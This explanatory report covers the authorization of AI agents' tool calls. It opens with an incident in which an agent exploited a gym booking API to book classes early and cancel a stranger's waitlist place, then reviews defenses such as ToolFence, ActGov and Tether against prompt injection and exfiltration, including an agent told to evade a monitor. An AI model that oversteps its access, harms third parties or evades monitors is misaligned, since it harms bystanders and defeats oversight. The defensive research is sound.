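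The agent found two flaws in the API of the gym's booking software, which let it book classes months before booking was meant to open and cancel other members' reservations. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes the agent's messages to Bird. The agent had tested cancellation by removing the person at the top of a waitlist, which moved Bird from fourth place to third. Bird told it to undo this, and it replied that it couldn't. The server returned status code 403 ("forbidden") to attempts to book or join a waitlist for somebody else, so only the stranger could rejoin, at the back of the queue.

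Accounts differ on whether Bird had already asked to be moved up when the first cancellation happened. According to The Next Web, the ABC reported that the cancellation came before he asked. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* put his question first. The passage quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) fits either version, because it puts his question before the agent's report but doesn't give the time of the cancellation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the episode to 30 April and describes the removal as part of the agent's testing.

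The software company told the ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, so the technical details come only from the agent's messages. Bird works for a company that sells AI products, which made some readers suspicious. His post says the agent could cancel other people's reservations but doesn't describe it cancelling any. Still, this kind of flaw is common.

### A missing object-level check

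Broken object-level authorisation comes first in OWASP's 2023 list of API risks. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* describes it as the most common and damaging API vulnerability. It occurs when a server identifies the caller but acts on whatever record the caller names, without checking that the caller may use it. In an example from *API 01:2023*, a caller changes `shop1` to `shop2` in a request and receives another shop's financial information.

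Hard-to-guess identifiers don't solve the problem. The removed gym member's identifier contained 32 random-looking characters, so the agent presumably got it from the API.

The missing check is short:

```
to cancel reservation R:
    look up R
    if R belongs to the caller, or the caller works at the gym:
        cancel R
    otherwise:
        refuse with status 403
```

The exception lets staff cancel for members who phone in.

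It is hard to remember the check everywhere. The Japanese translation of OWASP's entry, *API1:2023 オブジェクトレベル認可の不備 (Broken Object Level Authorization)*, calls for it on every endpoint that takes a record's identifier and acts on the record. Suppose an API has 60 such endpoints and its developers have a 99% chance of getting the check right on each. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 60 are right is about 55%. Developers can improve those odds by writing the check once, in a shared function that every endpoint uses to fetch a reservation.

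### The four guardrails at the gym

The software company owns the API. Bird was both the agent's operator and its user. Each of them could have used all four guardrails:

| Guardrail | Used by the software company | Used by Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Lists every operation that takes a reservation, so testers can try each from the wrong account | Lists the cancellation, but doesn't reveal the missing check |
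| Logging | Flags cancellations of other people's places and keeps the details needed to restore them | Records the cancellation once it has happened |
| Authorisation | Refuses the call because the reservation is a stranger's | Can refuse every cancellation except those of Bird's own bookings |
| Validation | Probably passes the call | Probably passes the call |

Validation wouldn't have helped either of them much, because the cancellation request probably had the right form. To pass, it only needed to name an existing operation and an existing reservation.

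The company could have found the flaw before any agent did by making a reservation from one dummy account and trying to cancel it from another. Bird's agent ran much the same test on a real person's reservation. Bird could have checked for the flaw safely only if a friend at the gym had agreed to lose a booking.

To stop the early bookings, the server needed a rule that compared the class date with the current date. An object-level check would not have stopped them because the reservations were Bird's own.

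Bird could have given the agent tools only for booking and joining waitlists, with no browser or command line. If he also wanted it to cancel classes, his software could have kept a list of the reservations it had made for him and refused to cancel any others, which is an object-level check that doesn't need the gym's records. This check would have restrained only Bird's agent, and only while the agent had no other way to reach the API.

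A gateway on either side would have needed to read the body of each request. The gym's software uses GraphQL, a style of API in which requests usually all go to one address and name the operation in the body. A gateway that read only the method and path couldn't have distinguished a booking from a cancellation.

The Next Web reports that Graham Barlow of TechRadar now adds a line to every agent prompt telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. The line is easy to add, but Microsoft's test showed that written instructions alone don't reliably restrain an agent.

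### The case for the owner

Every client has to go through the server. Any member who knew how to write a web request could have used the cancellation flaw without an agent. If 5,000 members run agents, one change to the server protects the waitlist from all of them, but restraining the agents means persuading 5,000 people. Some of them would gain from refusing, since a cancellation moves them up the queue. The person who lost the place had no control over Bird's agent and depended on the software company.

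The owner's check is also fast. Surapani and colleagues say a database permission check takes microseconds, while a decision that considers the task and the source of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

Niusha Shafiabady, head of the IT discipline at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that AI found the vulnerability but didn't create it. Schneier expects agents to find and exploit whatever weaknesses exist, and concludes that defences have to improve very fast.

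The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which advises the public on cyber security, responded to the ABC's report within a day. It asked software makers to scan their products for vulnerabilities and use appropriate authentication. The second request does not address the problem at the gym, which was a missing authorisation check. The server could evidently identify which member was calling, because it blocked Bird's agent from booking for others.

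Relying on API owners assumes they are competent. One reader of Schneier's blog described a family friend with no background in software who is building a website to manage holiday rentals. As more people without that background build services, more APIs will lack the checks they need.

### The case for the operator

Suppose a clerk asks Firm 7's agent to send a reminder about invoice 12, and the agent sends one about invoice 13, whose customer has already agreed to pay next week. Firm 7 owns both invoices and both are unpaid, so the invoicing service has no basis for rejecting the call. Only Firm 7 has the clerk's request. An ownership check would also have allowed the PocketOS deletion, because the data belonged to the account whose token the agent used.

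Operators also can't fix other people's servers, so a user whose agent works with dozens of services has to assume that some will carry out requests they should refuse. The Australian Signals Directorate advises individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions, particularly when other users might be affected. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that anyone running AI models needs independent safeguards, because security can't depend solely on a model's judgment of what is appropriate.

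Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from leading laboratories will usually reject such behaviour. That should make these incidents rarer, but operators can't rely on it as a limit.

Some companies sell operators a separate layer of control. According to The Next Web, Arcade raised $60 million in June for software that sits outside the agent and checks each request against the user's permissions. To stop the gym cancellation, that software would have had to look up whose reservation it was, either through the gym's API or in a list of Bird's bookings.

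### One denied call at six enforcement points

Surapani and colleagues give the example of a calendar assistant that reads a meeting invitation containing an instruction to email out the user's salary details. The software labels the user's request for a summary of meetings as trusted and the text of the invitations as untrusted. The check can deny the resulting calls both because they fall outside the task and because the instruction to make them is traced to untrusted text. The user can later review the denial and approve the call once, narrow it or leave it blocked.

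The outcome depends on where the check runs. The middle column of the table below follows Surapani and colleagues' analysis, and the last column applies the same reasoning to the gym.

| Enforcement point | The salary email | The gym cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Guard beside the model | Can block the email, but needs other software to trace the request to the invitation | Can block a proposed cancellation |
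| Guard over the whole run | Denies it, using the task and the source of the request | Denies it if the task covers only booking |
| Wrapper around one tool | Can block outside recipients, including legitimate ones | Can restrict cancellations to Bird's own bookings |
| Sandbox around the agent | Allows it if the agent may use the email service | Allows it if the agent may use the gym's site |
| Gateway | Has to allow or deny all outside email, unless the call carries details of the task | Has to allow or deny all cancellations, unless it can look up the owner |
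| API server | Can refuse a call that bypasses the operator's checks, but often has only the credential to go on | Can compare the reservation's owner with the caller |

The salary record and the email account belong to the user, so ownership checks on those servers would pass both calls. The operator's software has to supply the fact that the user asked only for a summary of meetings. In the gym case, however, the reservation belonged to someone else, and the server could establish that from its own records regardless of what Bird had asked for.

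The trace is a worked example rather than an experiment. It assumes that the software can track which text influenced each call, which Surapani and colleagues list as an unsolved problem when a model summarises trusted and untrusted text together.

In principle, the operator could send the task with each call so the server could check both. Current systems rarely do this. In the standard MCP arrangement, the access token identifies the agent's software but not the person it works for. Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform has the same gap. Surapani and colleagues also assessed a hypothetical workflow in which one organisation's agent passes work to another's, and it met none of their seven requirements.

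Sending the task wouldn't replace the object-level check. If Firm 7's software sent a message saying that a clerk wanted a reminder about invoice 90, the invoicing service would have to trust Firm 7 about what the clerk wanted, and would still need to look up who owned the invoice.

### Rate limits and safe retries

The API's owner can also limit the damage from calls that pass an ownership check. *Your Agent Is an API Client. Defend It Like One* (Kaithapuram, 2026) warns that agents with valid credentials can overwhelm an API and send duplicate requests.

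The automation company n8n has added a rate limit for each API key, according to *n8n Puts Per-Key Rate Limits and Idempotency Keys on Its Public API* (2026). On its platform, a workflow step runs once for each item in a list, so a long list can produce a burst of calls. Such a limit would stop call E, the thousandth read in an hour. If the agent has its own key, Firm 7's other software can keep working when the agent reaches the limit. A rate limit wouldn't have helped at the gym, where a single call did the damage.

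An idempotency key makes a request safe to repeat. Suppose Firm 7's agent sends a reminder and the connection fails before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the reminder went out, so it tries again, and the customer may get two. Aniebo (2026), in *How to Design APIs for AI Agents*, includes such duplicated effects among the results of agents' wrong guesses. With an idempotency key, the process works like this:

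1. Firm 7's software attaches a unique key to the first request.
2. The invoicing service sends the reminder and stores the result under that key.
3. Firm 7's software repeats the request with the same key.
4. The service finds the key and returns the stored result without sending another reminder.

Both companies have to help prevent duplicate reminders. If the model writes a new call with a new key, the service will treat it as a second reminder. Firm 7's software should therefore create the key and reuse it for every attempt at the same reminder.

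API owners can also help correct unauthorised changes after they happen. Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym* advises gyms to ask their software suppliers about activity logs and the ability to reverse such changes. The booking software could have held the cancelled place for a while, as Railway now does with deletions, and messaged the member. The Next Web found no sign that anyone had contacted the person who lost the place.

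### The dispute over blame

The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had asked whether the agent could move him to first place, although the gym offered no legitimate way to do that. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* defends Bird, who had started by asking for a booking, a standard example in advertisements for agents. It would be odd to expect users to tell an agent not to hack anything. Barlow thought the gym's system should have been harder to break.

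Roth's argument is weaker if the cancellation came before Bird's question. Even if it came afterwards, asking whether something is possible isn't the same as asking for it. But the order matters only for blame, since the server should have refused the cancellation either way.

The law doesn't yet give a clear answer. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that software can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. Liability could fall on the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model or the operator of the vulnerable system. Delaney said liability would depend on what the user authorised, which risks people could reasonably anticipate, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce.

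Published standards could help establish what counts as reasonable care. OWASP's API list already covers API owners, and in September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agents.

### Evidence that would settle the division of duties

The server could have stopped the gym cancellation by checking ownership, but the same check would have allowed the PocketOS deletion. Two incidents can't show which kind is more common. Investigators could collect many harmful calls and record which fact would have been enough to stop each one, such as the record's owner or the user's task. If most calls involved other people's records, API owners should carry the main duty. If most involved the user's own, better ownership checks would prevent few of them and operators would have to do more. Providers' incident records would be a better source than news reports,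 which favour striking stories.

It would also help to know how often the APIs that agents use lack object-level checks. Researchers could measure this with two dummy accounts and the owners' permission. Suppose an agent can reach 50 APIs, each with 20 operations that need the check. The agent would have about one way to harm a stranger if one operation in 1,000 lacked the check, and about 20 if one in 50 did. In the first case, its operator might reasonably leave the problem to the owners.

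An experiment could run the same tasks with checks on the server, in the operator's software, and in both. It should count harm to the user separately from harm to strangers, because the API's owner and the agent's operator have different reasons to prevent each. It should also count the legitimate calls that each arrangement blocks. Surapani and colleagues note that studies almost always omit this figure, even though a system that denied every call would score perfectly against attacks. They propose a benchmark that labels in advance which calls are authorised.

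Who should hold the control also depends on how quickly companies fix flaws. Bird had his agent report the flaw to the software company. If companies usually add a missing check within days of being told, operators need extra protection only for a short time, but if repairs take months, operators will need to restrict their agents' calls themselves.

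## Fixed rules or rules drawn up for each task

If a clerk asks for a reminder about invoice 12 and Firm 7's agent proposes one about invoice 13, the three-rule policy for the invoicing API permits the call, because the policy allows reminders about any unpaid invoice that Firm 7 owns. A rule written for this request alone could permit one reminder about invoice 12 and nothing else.

In practice, a language model writes that narrower rule each time a clerk asks for something, and the rule usually takes effect without anyone reading it. Firm 7 can review and test a fixed policy before the agent goes into service, but that policy has to allow every reminder a clerk might want.

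Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at Google, argue in *Sapien* that fixed rules can't properly limit a general-purpose assistant. A user might ask it to refund whoever sent money last week, or only to summarise an inbox. A fixed policy that permits payments exposes the user to theft during the summary, and one that forbids them makes the refund impossible. Tiffany and colleagues accept that fixed rules suit a single-purpose agent, a description that fits Firm 7's agent fairly well.

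Fixed rules are easier to test than rules drawn up for each task. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a program that uses a language model to turn a written policy into fixed rules, then replays the rules over records of past runs. In one replay, a rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had gone on to succeed, so the developers knew to repair it. A company can also use old requests to test a model that writes rules for each task, but it can't test the rule for a new request until that request arrives.

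Testing doesn't guarantee that a fixed rule is right. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a wrong rule or a missing exception still produces a wrong decision, and a fixed rule will produce it every time.

### How ToolFence limits who gets paid

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a payment tool called `send_money`, which takes a recipient and an amount. For an agent to carry out a user's request to pay $100 to BillPay, its list of allowed tools must include `send_money`. But planted text could then lead the agent to send the $100 to an attacker called Mallory instead, and the list would allow that too.

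ToolFence also limits the arguments:

1. Before the agent reads any outside material, a model called the compiler receives the user's request and tool schemas that the operator has reviewed.
2. The compiler writes a plan. It permits one use of `send_money`, with BillPay as the recipient and 100 as the amount.
3. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code checks the tool, the stage of the task, the sensitive arguments and the number of uses left. The call has to pass all these checks.
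4. The code reserves the single use before making the payment, so the agent can't repeat it.

The plan can also require an argument to come from a particular source. If the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, the account number has to appear in what the agent read from that bill. This blocks payment to an account number that came from a stranger's email. But if an attacker can edit the bill, a check on the source alone would still accept the attacker's number.

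If the agent needs a call that the plan doesn't cover, a separate model decides whether to add permission for it. This model receives the user's request and the required source of each argument, but not the account number that the agent proposed.

Li, Cao and Xiao assumed that an attacker could plant text in tool results, web pages, files and tool descriptions, but couldn't alter the user's request, the agent's model or the software that checks calls. The table gives results for an agent running on Qwen3-max, with GPT-4.1-mini as the compiler.

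| Benchmark | Main kind of attack | Attack success, without and with ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in tool results | 21.2%, 0.0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | Instructions in tool results and stored memory | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over a long task | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

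No AgentDojo attack succeeded with the other three models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma 3 27B) either. In a test on Agent Security Bench with Llama, removing the argument checks raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%, which supports the point of the `send_money` example.

Across 200 AgentDojo runs, ToolFence increased the average run time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, a factor of 1.63. In a separate test of false denials, it accepted all 227 legitimate calls. The researchers had added some of those calls to match their attacks, so the sample doesn't represent ordinary work. With only 227 calls, the true false-denial rate could still be as high as about 1.3%.

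### How ActGov separates facts from decisions

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed security rules with a boundary drawn for each task. The program first works out from the user's request which tools and resources the task needs, and blocks every call outside that boundary.

For each remaining call, the system fills in a set of facts. Ordinary code supplies those that don't require interpreting text, such as whether the tool sends data outside. A language model supplies others, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted email, and must choose from a fixed list of answers. The code then applies the security rules to these facts. Some rules forbid an action, such as sending data out because of planted text. Others require a further step, such as approval, when the target is uncertain.

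GPT-5.5 drafted the security rules over ten rounds, using tool specifications, ordinary tasks and attacks that had got through earlier versions. After each change, a program called Z3 searched for a set of facts for which the rules would give a decision that broke a stated safety requirement. If Z3 found one, the rules needed more work. Otherwise, they met the requirement for every possible set of facts. People also reviewed the rules before the researchers froze them.

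Z3 can't check whether the model reports the facts correctly. Suppose the clerk asks about invoice 12 and the agent takes the number 13 from an email. A rule can stop the reminder if the model reports that 13 came from the email, but not if it reports that 13 came from the clerk.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could control outside content and influence the calls the agent proposed, but couldn't change the user's request, the tool specifications or the rules. They also assumed that every call had to pass through ActGov. They tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on *AgentDyn*, a newer benchmark by Li, Wen and colleagues (2026). AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent must change its plan as it goes, and some instructions from third parties are helpful.

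| Agent's model | AgentDojo tasks completed, without and with ActGov | AgentDyn tasks completed, without and with | AgentDyn attack success, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 85.7%, 71.4% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 4.6%, 0.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.7%, 73.5% | 65.0%, 61.7% | 3.6%, 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8%, 75.5% | 76.7%, 60.0% | 8.6%, 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.3%, 61.2% | 46.7%, 43.3% | 11.1%, 0.7% |

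With ActGov, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded. The main results don't include a running time or a false-denial rate. The best indication of false denials is the drop in completed tasks, which reached 16.7 percentage points with DeepSeek on AgentDyn.

The rules worked badly outside the benchmark they came from. DeepSeek completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn's tasks with rules developed on AgentDojo, and 22.4% of AgentDojo's tasks with rules developed on AgentDyn. No attacks succeeded in either case, but an agent that completes so few tasks also gives attacks few chances to succeed.

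Even the 60.0% on AgentDyn may overstate how well the rules work. Zhang and colleagues developed the rules on half the attack cases and tested them on the other half. The published scores are consistent with a test set that included all 60 user tasks, so the researchers had probably already adjusted the rules to many of the same tasks, paired with different attacks.

### The same banking tasks under both kinds of rule

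Results from different papers are hard to compare. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate without a defence ranged from 3.1% to 26.4% across the ToolFence and ActGov tests, depending on the model and the attacks.

In a closer comparison, Yu and colleagues ran NOMOS and Progent on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with the same planted instructions and the same agent model, Gemma 4 26B. NOMOS supplied the fixed rules, and Progent ran in its automatic mode. In Shi and colleagues' design of that mode, a model sets each tool's permissions from the user's request and can update them during the task.

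| Rules | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Written for each task (Progent) | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| Fixed (NOMOS) | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

With only 16 tasks, the 8.3-point gap between the two defences in the last column could easily be due to chance, though the gap under attack is less likely to be. But NOMOS's developers ran the test and wrote the banking policy, while a fairly small model wrote Progent's rules. Yu and colleagues note that in Progent's own tests with GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 1.0% with model-written rules and zero with handwritten ones.

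Two requests accounted for 12 of the 16 successful attacks on Progent. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month", and in the other, to pay the bill in a named file. Neither request included an account number, so a rule based on the request couldn't specify the recipient. NOMOS's fixed rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who already appeared in the account's transaction history. It stopped every payment to the attacker's account.

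The fixed rule also blocked the legitimate payment for the bill in the named file, because the payee's number appeared only in that file. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent a planted payment to somebody already in the history, which the rule permits.

Fixed rules did much worse on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where they cut completion from 90.5% to 14.3%. People often ask an agent in a messaging program to act on content it finds, such as summarising an article that Bob posted and sending the summary to the team. NOMOS's rules blocked the agent from opening links that the user hadn't named, which stopped the legitimate task along with the attack.

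The matched comparison covered only banking, so it doesn't show whether Progent would have done better on Slack. Sapien, which writes rules for each task, completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an undefended agent. Sapien was tested with newer and more capable models, so its result can't be fairly compared with NOMOS's.

### Errors in rules that a model writes

A model makes mistakes whether it writes rules once or for every task. NOMOS's automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the model's draft rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. In one draft, an instruction to authenticate customers before doing anything else became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have started.

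Other mistakes make rules too loose. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined access rules that a model wrote in one attempt. The model left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one, and the condition on a record's status in 44%. At Firm 7, the first mistake would allow a reminder about another firm's invoice (call D), and the second could allow a reminder about a bill the customer has already paid.

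Models are also unreliable at judging when they need help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model labelled 120 tools by their consequences so that users' rules could refer to the labels. It gave exactly the right labels for 72.5% of the tools, but only three tools fell below the threshold for asking the user to check.

A reviewer has time to find such mistakes in a fixed policy. A mistake in a rule written for one task lasts only until the task ends, but probably nobody will notice it before then. *Environment Steering* (2026) checked its model-written rules by hand, which a company could hardly do for each request.

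The stronger models in the Sapien tests made subtler errors. One rule blocked a legitimate call because it required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, while the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury". Another specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but did not restrict the new recipient.

### Vague requests

A rule based on a vague request will be vague too. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that if a user asks an agent to reply to Bob and the inbox contains emails from two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either, even if one of them is an attacker. They suggest that a future version should detect such requests and ask the user which Bob to answer. That would help, but an assistant that asks too often is much less useful.

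A clear request can also set the wrong boundary. In one test, ToolFence accepted five of 285 unauthorised calls, all in one task whose request gave the attacker's account number as that of the user's new landlord. Li, Cao and Xiao assumed that attackers couldn't alter the request, but a real attacker might persuade the user to change it.

Fixed lists have this problem too. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) analyses 22 runs in which automatic checks raised false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient only in free text, which the list of permitted recipients didn't reflect. In the other seven, the policy was ambiguous, for example about whether permission to post on a website covered every page.

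### Tasks that change midway

When a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, nobody can write a precise rule until the agent has read the list. Sapien leaves a gap in the rules, lets the agent fetch the list, and then has a model write rules for the tasks on it. The user has in effect let the list's author, and anyone else who can edit the list, give the agent instructions.

ToolFence handles unexpected steps by letting its reviewing model add permissions. Without this feature, the share of tasks completed under attack on Agent Security Bench fell from 44.3% to 35.8% with Llama, lower than with no defence, while attack success hardly changed. This supports the claim that a plan fixed at the start is too rigid.

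The results on AgentLAB show the danger of flexible rules. AgentLAB's attackers spread their instructions over several records so that a harmful action looks like a necessary step in the user's task. Between 20% and 38% of these attacks succeeded against ToolFence, depending on the agent's model. Li, Cao and Xiao found that the reviewing model sometimes granted overly broad permissions.

### Misleading the model that extracts facts

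ActGov's fact-extracting model may read the same planted text as the agent. Zhang and colleagues reply that the model can only choose among set answers and has no power to allow a call. This prevents an attacker from inventing a new permission, but one wrong answer about where an account number came from could still let a harmful call through. The attacks in AgentDojo target the agent, so they are a weak test of whether an attacker could mislead the extractor. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 128 papers for *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, report that attackers who adapt to model-based detectors often get past them.

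Code can check some facts without a model. ToolFence, for example, can compare an account number with the text of the user's request. Whether an email faithfully summarises a document is harder to check with code.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien's rules under a harsher assumption, that the attacker controls the agent and every model that reads text the attacker can influence. They checked whether any sequence of calls the rules permitted would achieve the attacker's goal. The rules blocked 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks in programs such as GitHub and Notion, they blocked 62% to 85%, compared with 22% to 35% for lists of allowed tools. Most of the remaining attacks involved content, such as false statements in a file the agent was supposed to write.

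### Requiring a call to pass both

Firm 7 could use both kinds of rule and permit a call only if it passes both. If a model then makes a mistake in the rule for one task, the fixed rules still block every call they forbid. The ownership condition would still stop call D, and the narrower rule for the task could stop the reminder about invoice 13.

This arrangement increases false denials because either set of rules can block a legitimate call. In the banking test, NOMOS's fixed rule would have blocked payment of the bill in the named file, no matter how well a model had written the rule for that task.

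### False denials in long, ordinary work

The Toolathlon tests come closest to measuring false denials in long tasks. With no attacker present and the agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 233 calls over 108 tasks, about two per task. The agent recovered from 84% of these within one retry, and its completion rate stayed within 4% of an undefended agent's.

Recovery was harder on AgentDojo's shorter tasks. Across four models, Sapien blocked 54 calls in 388 runs, and a permitted call followed only 17 of them. Most of the blocked calls were meant to make the change the user had asked for, such as an edit to a payment, so the agent had no other way to make it. These figures combine false denials with calls that Sapien was right to block, so they don't give a false-denial rate.

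The delay Sapien adds also matters more for short tasks. On Toolathlon, Sapien raised the average time from 548 to 679 seconds. On AgentDojo, writing the rules alone took 43 to 100 seconds, which is long when the task is only to set a reminder.

A better test would give the same agent several weeks of real requests, in the words staff used, with fixed rules, with rules drawn up for each task, and with both together. People who didn't know which rules had blocked a call would judge whether the call was legitimate. The researchers would also count the harmful calls that each arrangement allowed. The test would include planted text written to mislead a model that extracts facts.

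Small differences in the false-denial rate would have a large effect over many calls. If false denials are independent and affect one legitimate call in 1,000, an agent has about a 95% chance of making 50 legitimate calls without one. At one in 100, the chance is about 61%. ToolFence's perfect score came from 227 calls, which are too few to distinguish between those rates.

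## Judging one call or the whole sequence

An agent can do harm through a series of calls that are each permitted. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a banking agent that make the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the first run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the payment goes to an account that appears in the transaction history. In the second, the inbox holds a planted request for money, and the payment goes to an account number that appears only in that message. Checking the payment alone can't distinguish the two runs.

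An agent that reads a private file and then sends a message can leak the file in the same way. Call E, the thousandth read of an invoice in an hour, raises a different problem, which is the total number of reads.

### Two rules that need a memory

A check without memory computes its decision d from the request r alone, so d = f(r). If it lets Firm 7's agent read one of the firm's invoices, it will also allow the thousandth identical request. Cedar works this way, and InfoQ (2026) notes that this consistency makes its rules easier to audit. A check with memory also keeps a state s, computes d = f(r, s), and updates s as the agent works.

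For call E, the state is a list of times:

```
on a request to read an invoice:
    discard this key's recorded reads from over an hour ago
    if 200 reads remain:
        refuse
    otherwise:
        record the current time and allow the read
```

The software has to count earlier requests and record the new one in a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both take the last place under the limit. ToolFence avoids this by reserving a payment before making it.

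For the private file, the state is a set of labels. The agent's context is the text that its model works from:

```
when the agent reads a private file:
    label the agent's context private
when the agent writes a file from a private context:
    label that file private
when a program copies a file:
    give the copy the original's label
on a request to send a message outside the firm:
    refuse if the context is private
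```

Rules of this second type use a record of where data came from. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from a record of who gave authority to whom, and argue that a decision about a call needs both.

Kekatos and colleagues tested a payee rule on recorded runs of GPT-4o from AgentDojo's banking tasks. The rule flags a payment to anyone who hasn't already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data, written as transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆known(p), where p is the payee and ◆ means "at some earlier point". It caught 70% of successful attacks and flagged 24% of harmless runs, while a simpler rule that flagged every payment caught 79% and flagged 44%. There were only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs from many models, the payee rule cleared 75 that the simpler rule had flagged.

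### Limits on totals

Dogwood, a policy language that Amazon introduced in August 2026, adds conditions about past events to Cedar. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can require that an event happened within a given period, count matching events, or add up their values. One example permits a share sale only if someone approved the same stock and number of shares in the past hour. A rule that adds up refunds could cap an agent's total, which a limit on each refund can't do.

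When a rule counts the same kind of action that it governs, the count includes the current request. To allow 200 reads, Firm 7 would therefore have to forbid a read when the count exceeds 200.

A more serious weakness is that Amazon keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. Amazon warns that a new session starts at zero. If Firm 7's software opened a new session for every clerk's request, the agent could read a thousand invoices over five sessions without breaking the limit. The invoicing service could prevent this by counting reads per key, as n8n does for its rate limits.

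A Dogwood condition can cover at most 24 hours, so it can't set a weekly limit. A cap of 200 reads an hour still allows 4,800 a day, so restricting an agent that copies a customer list slowly would also require a daily limit.

### How Tether follows data

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, present a monitor for agents that run commands in a shell, a program that executes typed commands. In their example, a company lets its agent upload status reports to GitHub but wants to keep a file called `servers.csv` private. The agent takes three steps:

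1. It uploads `report.txt`, which is harmless.
2. It copies `servers.csv` over `report.txt`.
3. It uploads `report.txt` again, with exactly the same command as before.

Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. Its policies use labels to refer to the past. Each file f has a label σ(f) on a scale from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and the agent's context has a label T. A second scale separates trusted from untrusted data. The symbol ⊔ below means the stricter of two labels.

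| Action | Change in labels |
|---|---|
| The agent reads f | T becomes T ⊔ σ(f) |
| The agent writes to f | σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T |
| A program copies f to g | g takes f's label, or its folder's if that is stricter |
| The agent uploads f | None |

The sample policy allows an upload to an outside site only if T ⊔ σ(f) is Public. In step 2, `report.txt` takes the label Sensitive from `servers.csv`, so the policy blocks step 3. The rule still works if the agent first copies the data through ten temporary files, because each copy keeps the label.

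Tether runs a command in a disposable copy of the file system, because the command's text doesn't reliably show what it will do. It records the command's requests to the operating system, holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy, and translates what it observes into 11 kinds of action, such as "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits all the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

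### Typed tools and a general shell

Dogwood keeps an event log instead of labels, and its rules work much better with some tools than with others. If the agent copies files with a typed tool, which has separate, named inputs, the log records the source and the destination. A Dogwood rule can then distinguish the two uploads exactly, if the copy happened within the past 24 hours.

When an agent uses a general shell, the log contains only the text of each command. A rule has to match that text, so a rule written for `cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt` doesn't match `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt`, which has the same result.

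Even with typed tools, copying through a temporary file requires a second Dogwood rule. With m tools that can copy and chains of up to k copies, the rule writer needs m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. For three tools and chains of up to four copies, that is 120 patterns. Sistla and colleagues made this comparison themselves, and they acknowledge that Amazon's Strands Box, a sandbox that records which files many commands read and write, reduces the difference.

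Tether is also only approximate when an agent uses a shell, but it errs towards blocking. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote something unrelated.

### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They proved that adding a permissive rule can't cancel a denial, that the order of rules doesn't matter, and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven guarantees for the 24-rule policy in their experiments, including that Secret data never enters the agent's context if the context holds none at the start. The proofs hold for action sequences of any length.

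The proofs don't cover the translation from operating-system requests into actions. If Tether misses a copy, the label is wrong and the proofs no longer protect the file. Sistla and colleagues therefore generated test scripts that moved data in many ways, and told an agent to try to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name.

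### Tether's results

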